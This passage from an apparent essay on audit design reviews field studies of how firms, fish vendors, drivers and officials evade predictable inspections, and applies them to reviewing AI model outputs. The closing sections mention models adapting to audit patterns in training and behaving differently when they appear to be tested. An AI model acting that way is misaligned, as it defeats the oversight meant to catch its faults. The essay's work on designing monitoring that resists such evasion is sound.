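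An elusion test is better at detecting errors in how documents were selected than a reviewer's errors of judgment, because a reviewer who can't recognize a relevant document will also overlook it in the sample. Having a more experienced second reviewer read the sample would help.

The company could run the same test on its assistant by using 50 of its 500 daily checks on answers that its rule would have left unread. After 30 days it would have read 1,500 of these answers. If three of them were faulty, that would suggest about 200 missed faults a day, with a plausible range from 40 to 580. Because the assistant keeps producing new answers, unlike a lawyer's archive, the company would have to continue the test for as long as the assistant is in use.

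None of the live systems described here reviews a language model's output, so they cannot show whether AI developers allocate reviewers adaptively. To judge a developer's practice, outsiders would need to know how many outputs people read, how the developer selects them and what reviewers found in a random sample of the rest. Publishing only the number of violations caught would have the same limitation as integrity value, because the number could rise when reviewers got better at finding violations or when the model produced more of them.

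## Field evidence on how audited people respond

Field studies can show whether people learn an inspector's habits, which a replay of past records cannot do because everyone in the records has already acted. Researchers have followed firms, fish vendors, drivers, nursing homes and local officials who faced different chances of being checked. Many of those studied adjusted, sometimes by behaving better and sometimes by avoiding the inspector.

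### Staying below a visible threshold

Since 1995, Spain's tax authority has had a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below this threshold face the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are more experienced. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examined 285,570 firms that reported annual revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

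Far more firms than expected reported revenue just under €6 million. To measure the excess, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of firms further from this threshold and compared the curve with the actual numbers near it. Firms near the threshold cut their reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. This average includes many firms that made no cut, and those that did cut theirs by between €276,000 and €520,000.

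Avoiding the auditors seems to have mattered more to these firms than a tax cut. Firms with revenue below a certain limit also qualified for a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no cluster of firms below that limit, which rose over the years from €1.5 million to €8 million.

The main weakness is that firms were not randomly assigned to closer monitoring, and the data contain only what firms reported. A firm could stay under the line for closer monitoring by turning customers away, hiding sales or splitting itself in two. False reporting probably explains part of the response, because firms below the line reported higher spending on materials and lower wages, relative to revenue, than firms above it. Reporting both this way reduces a firm's tax bill, and lower output alone would not produce this pattern.

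A fixed threshold also allows the workload to outgrow the staff. The number of firms above the threshold tripled, from 11,107 to 34,923, while the unit's staff hardly changed. An AI company that reviewed every answer with a risk score above 0.8 would have the same problem as its output grew.

### Visits that people can predict

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Groups of vendors, called circuits, sell it in street markets and move between markets on fixed days of the week. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomized the fisheries agency's inspections across 106 circuits (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular schedule and 44 on varying days, and the other 23 served as a comparison group. The experiment also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200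 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers sent mystery shoppers to the stalls instead of relying on the inspectors' own records. The shoppers posed as customers and tried to buy hake on about 900 visits. The table gives the change in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, relative to the comparison group.

| Inspections | Change in stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Regular schedule | −6 points |
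| Varying days | −19 points |
| Twice a week | −7 points |
| Once a week | −16 points |

The difference between regular and varying days is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036), but the difference between once and twice a week could easily be (p = 0.28). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that extra visits backfire, though it gives some reason to doubt that they help.

Under the regular schedule, vendors sold less hake in the market that inspectors visited and kept selling it in the others. This is the switch from category A to category B in the audit game. The evidence is weaker than the evidence in the table, because the agency chose which market in each circuit to visit.

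Vendors also learned to hide their fish. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, an excuse that inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected circuits did one or the other. Inspections alone reduced openly displayed hake by 18 points, but the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant when hidden and "frozen" hake were included.

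Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit raises the vendor's estimate of the risk but also teaches the vendor how to avoid a fine. The expected gain from selling hake secretly is

v − F × p × (1 − g) − c,

where v is the profit, F the fine, p the perceived chance of a visit, g the chance that hiding works and c the cost of hiding. Suppose v is 1, F is 18 and p is 10%. Selling openly then loses 0.8 on average. If hiding costs 0.1 and works 70% of the time, selling secretly gains 0.36, and the vendor goes back to selling hake.

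In their simulation, frequent visits work better at first, then worse for a while as vendors learn to hide sooner, and better again in the long run. A one-month experiment may have fallen in the worse period, so it doesn't show that inspectors should generally come less often.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) tested whether predictable or unpredictable checkpoints better deter drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The study covered 183 police stations, of which 123 ran breath-test checkpoints, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Police either kept the checkpoint at the best location or rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Rotation both made the checks harder to predict and covered three roads instead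 of one.

Here the researchers model the drivers as facing a bandit problem, in which they learn by experience which roads the police are watching. Banerjee (2017), in the experiment's trial registry entry, reports that the best policy under this model would put half of the checks on roads that initially had less offending. Like the best policy in the audit game, this spreads checks beyond the most tempting target. But the figure comes from the fitted model, and the police did not test that policy.

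In a later version of the paper, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) point out that police could still gain by concentrating on the most productive location while offenders are learning about the crackdown. The fixed checkpoints failed even though the crackdown lasted only two months, which suggests that this learning period is short.

Predictability seems to do less harm in American nursing homes. Inspectors arrive unannounced but at fairly regular intervals. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) find that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same cycle. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender find that homes respond to inspection with more and better staff, fewer admissions and more temporary discharges. Inspectors may therefore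 see a home that is better staffed and less crowded than usual.

Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making inspection timing unpredictable would increase nursing homes' effort by the same amount as conducting 10% more inspections. According to the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents, that amounts to about 92 lives saved a year. The change would cost little, but the gain is modest compared with the one in Chile, where varying the inspection days had three times the effect of a regular schedule. Much of the difference probably arises because nursing homes can only guess roughly when inspectors will come, whereas Chilean vendors could learn the exact day and sell somewhere else. The nursing-home estimate also comes from a model, since no agency randomized the timing.

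### Raising the odds of an audit

Brazil's federal audit agency chooses which municipalities to audit by public lottery. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports an experiment run with the agency, which placed 120 municipalities in a separate lottery in May 2009. The agency wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later, a 25% chance, compared with about 5% a year elsewhere. The study compares those 30 with up to 90 municipalities outside the 120 that were audited around the same time.

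| Measure | At about 5% risk | Change at 25% risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | −10 points | −17 to −4 |
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 points | −25 to −5 |
| Households that health workers visit too rarely | 50% | about 0 | −21 to 21 |
| Households with the wrong cash benefit for their income | 14% | about 0 | −6 to 7 |

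Zamboni and Litschig attribute the differences to how severe the penalties are and how easily auditors can prove violations. Purchasing officials must document every step and can go to jail for fraud. Health workers can at worst lose their jobs, and an auditor would struggle to prove that a clinic was closed last month. Cash benefits depend on income and family size, which neighbors and local officials can see, so most recipients followed the rules without extra audits.

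The deterrence condition from game theory leads to a similar conclusion. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least 20 times the gain when the audit risk is 5%, but only four times the gain when the risk is 25%. Raising the risk from 5% to 25% therefore changes the behavior only of people whose penalty is between four and 20 times their gain, because smaller penalties still don't deter cheating and larger ones already did.

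The result for health care is less certain than the explanation implies. The confidence interval includes an improvement of 21 points, which is more than the estimated effect on purchasing. None of the other seven measures of health care improved significantly either, but the sample was small.

The purchasing result could also reflect officials hiding corruption better, or moving it to money that federal auditors do not examine. However, Zamboni and Litschig still find a reduction when they count only violations that are hard to conceal, and they see no shift in the pattern of spending. The higher audit risk lasted only a year, so the study cannot show whether officials would eventually find ways around a permanent increase.

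This audit was in one respect more predictable than the Chilean inspections, because the mayors knew the month of the draw. It still worked, probably because auditors examined purchase records going back to January 2009, so no period between visits was safe. Announcing an audit does little harm if the evidence will still be there when the auditor arrives. Zamboni and Litschig cite a similar result from Indonesia, where Benjamin Olken raised the chance of an audit on road projects from 4% to 100% and missing spending fell by eight percentage points.

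The letters also told mayors their odds of being audited, which they might otherwise have misjudged. Avis, Ferraz and Finan note in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* that Brazilian mayors are not perfectly informed about the probability of an audit, so being audited can change how they behave afterward. The theory of commitment assumes that the audited party knows the policy, but in the field someone may have to tell them.

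It also assumes that the auditor will carry out the policy. Zamboni and Litschig describe a program in India that recorded whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but after 18 months the program had no effect because its administrators had undermined it.

### Random visits against inspectors' judgment

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves.

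When inspectors used their own judgment, they concentrated heavily on a few plants. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure comes from simulating a model fitted to the experiment, and the regulator never ran the two policies side by side.

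The apparent conflict with the results from Chile and Rajasthan arises because the experiments varied different things. The Indian regulator randomized which plants to visit. In Chile and Rajasthan, the aim was to make the time or place of a check harder to guess. An inspector can visit dirty plants more often and still choose days that nobody can predict. The equalized policy in the audit game likewise combines targeting with unpredictability.

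Displacement probably also matters. Concentrating on known offenders has fewer drawbacks when they have nowhere else to go. A vendor can sell hake in another market and a driver can take another road, but a factory cannot easily move its pollution to a plant that inspectors ignore.

Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The inspectors' choices were much better than random selection but still far from ideal. Tax authorities may have a similar problem. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that tax authorities tend to concentrate audits on large firms, although small firms account for 43% of the unpaid tax in the UK.

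None of these experiments tested an algorithm that chooses whom to inspect and learns from each result. The Indian inspectors are the nearest comparison, because they also ranked targets using imperfect information. An algorithm might rank targets better, but if it used a fixed score and cutoff, people could try to stay below the cutoff, as they did with the Spanish threshold.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

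The sizes of these effects will not carry over to AI models, which face neither fines nor jail. The vendors and drivers also learned from experience within weeks. A model can adapt to an audit pattern during training, but once its weights are fixed, it learns nothing from new audits unless it has a memory or someone puts the information in its input. Models can also behave differently when their inputs suggest that they are being tested.

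The findings apply more directly to the people who use the models or label data for them. Someone who wants an assistant's help with fraud can try many requests, notice which ones lead to a suspended account and tell others. Something similar happened in Chile, where 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometers of an inspected circuit hid or "froze" their hake, while none did in markets farther away. Contractors who label data could similarly learn which of their answers are reviewed.

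An AI company has a large advantage over the inspectors in Chile because it can log every answer. If it reviews a random sample of last week's answers, it doesn't matter whether anyone knew when the review would happen. In this respect, the company is more like the Brazilian auditors, who had purchase records. The advantage is smaller for AI agents that act outside the company's systems, where the log may not show an action's effects.

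If Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had counted only the fish on display instead of also using mystery shoppers, they would have overestimated the effect of inspections. A company that measures success by what its usual reviewers find could make the same mistake when faults become harder to spot. It could copy the mystery shoppers by having a separate team review a random sample of answers, with more time for each one.

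Developers could also run the Chilean experiment more cheaply on models. They could train several copies from the same starting point, audit some on a predictable pattern and others at random, and compare the faults in their unaudited outputs. Wang and colleagues compared random and targeted audits in roughly this way on very small models. To test whether models respond as the vendors did, developers would also have to include faults that the training audits tend to miss, and have more careful reviewers look for them afterward.
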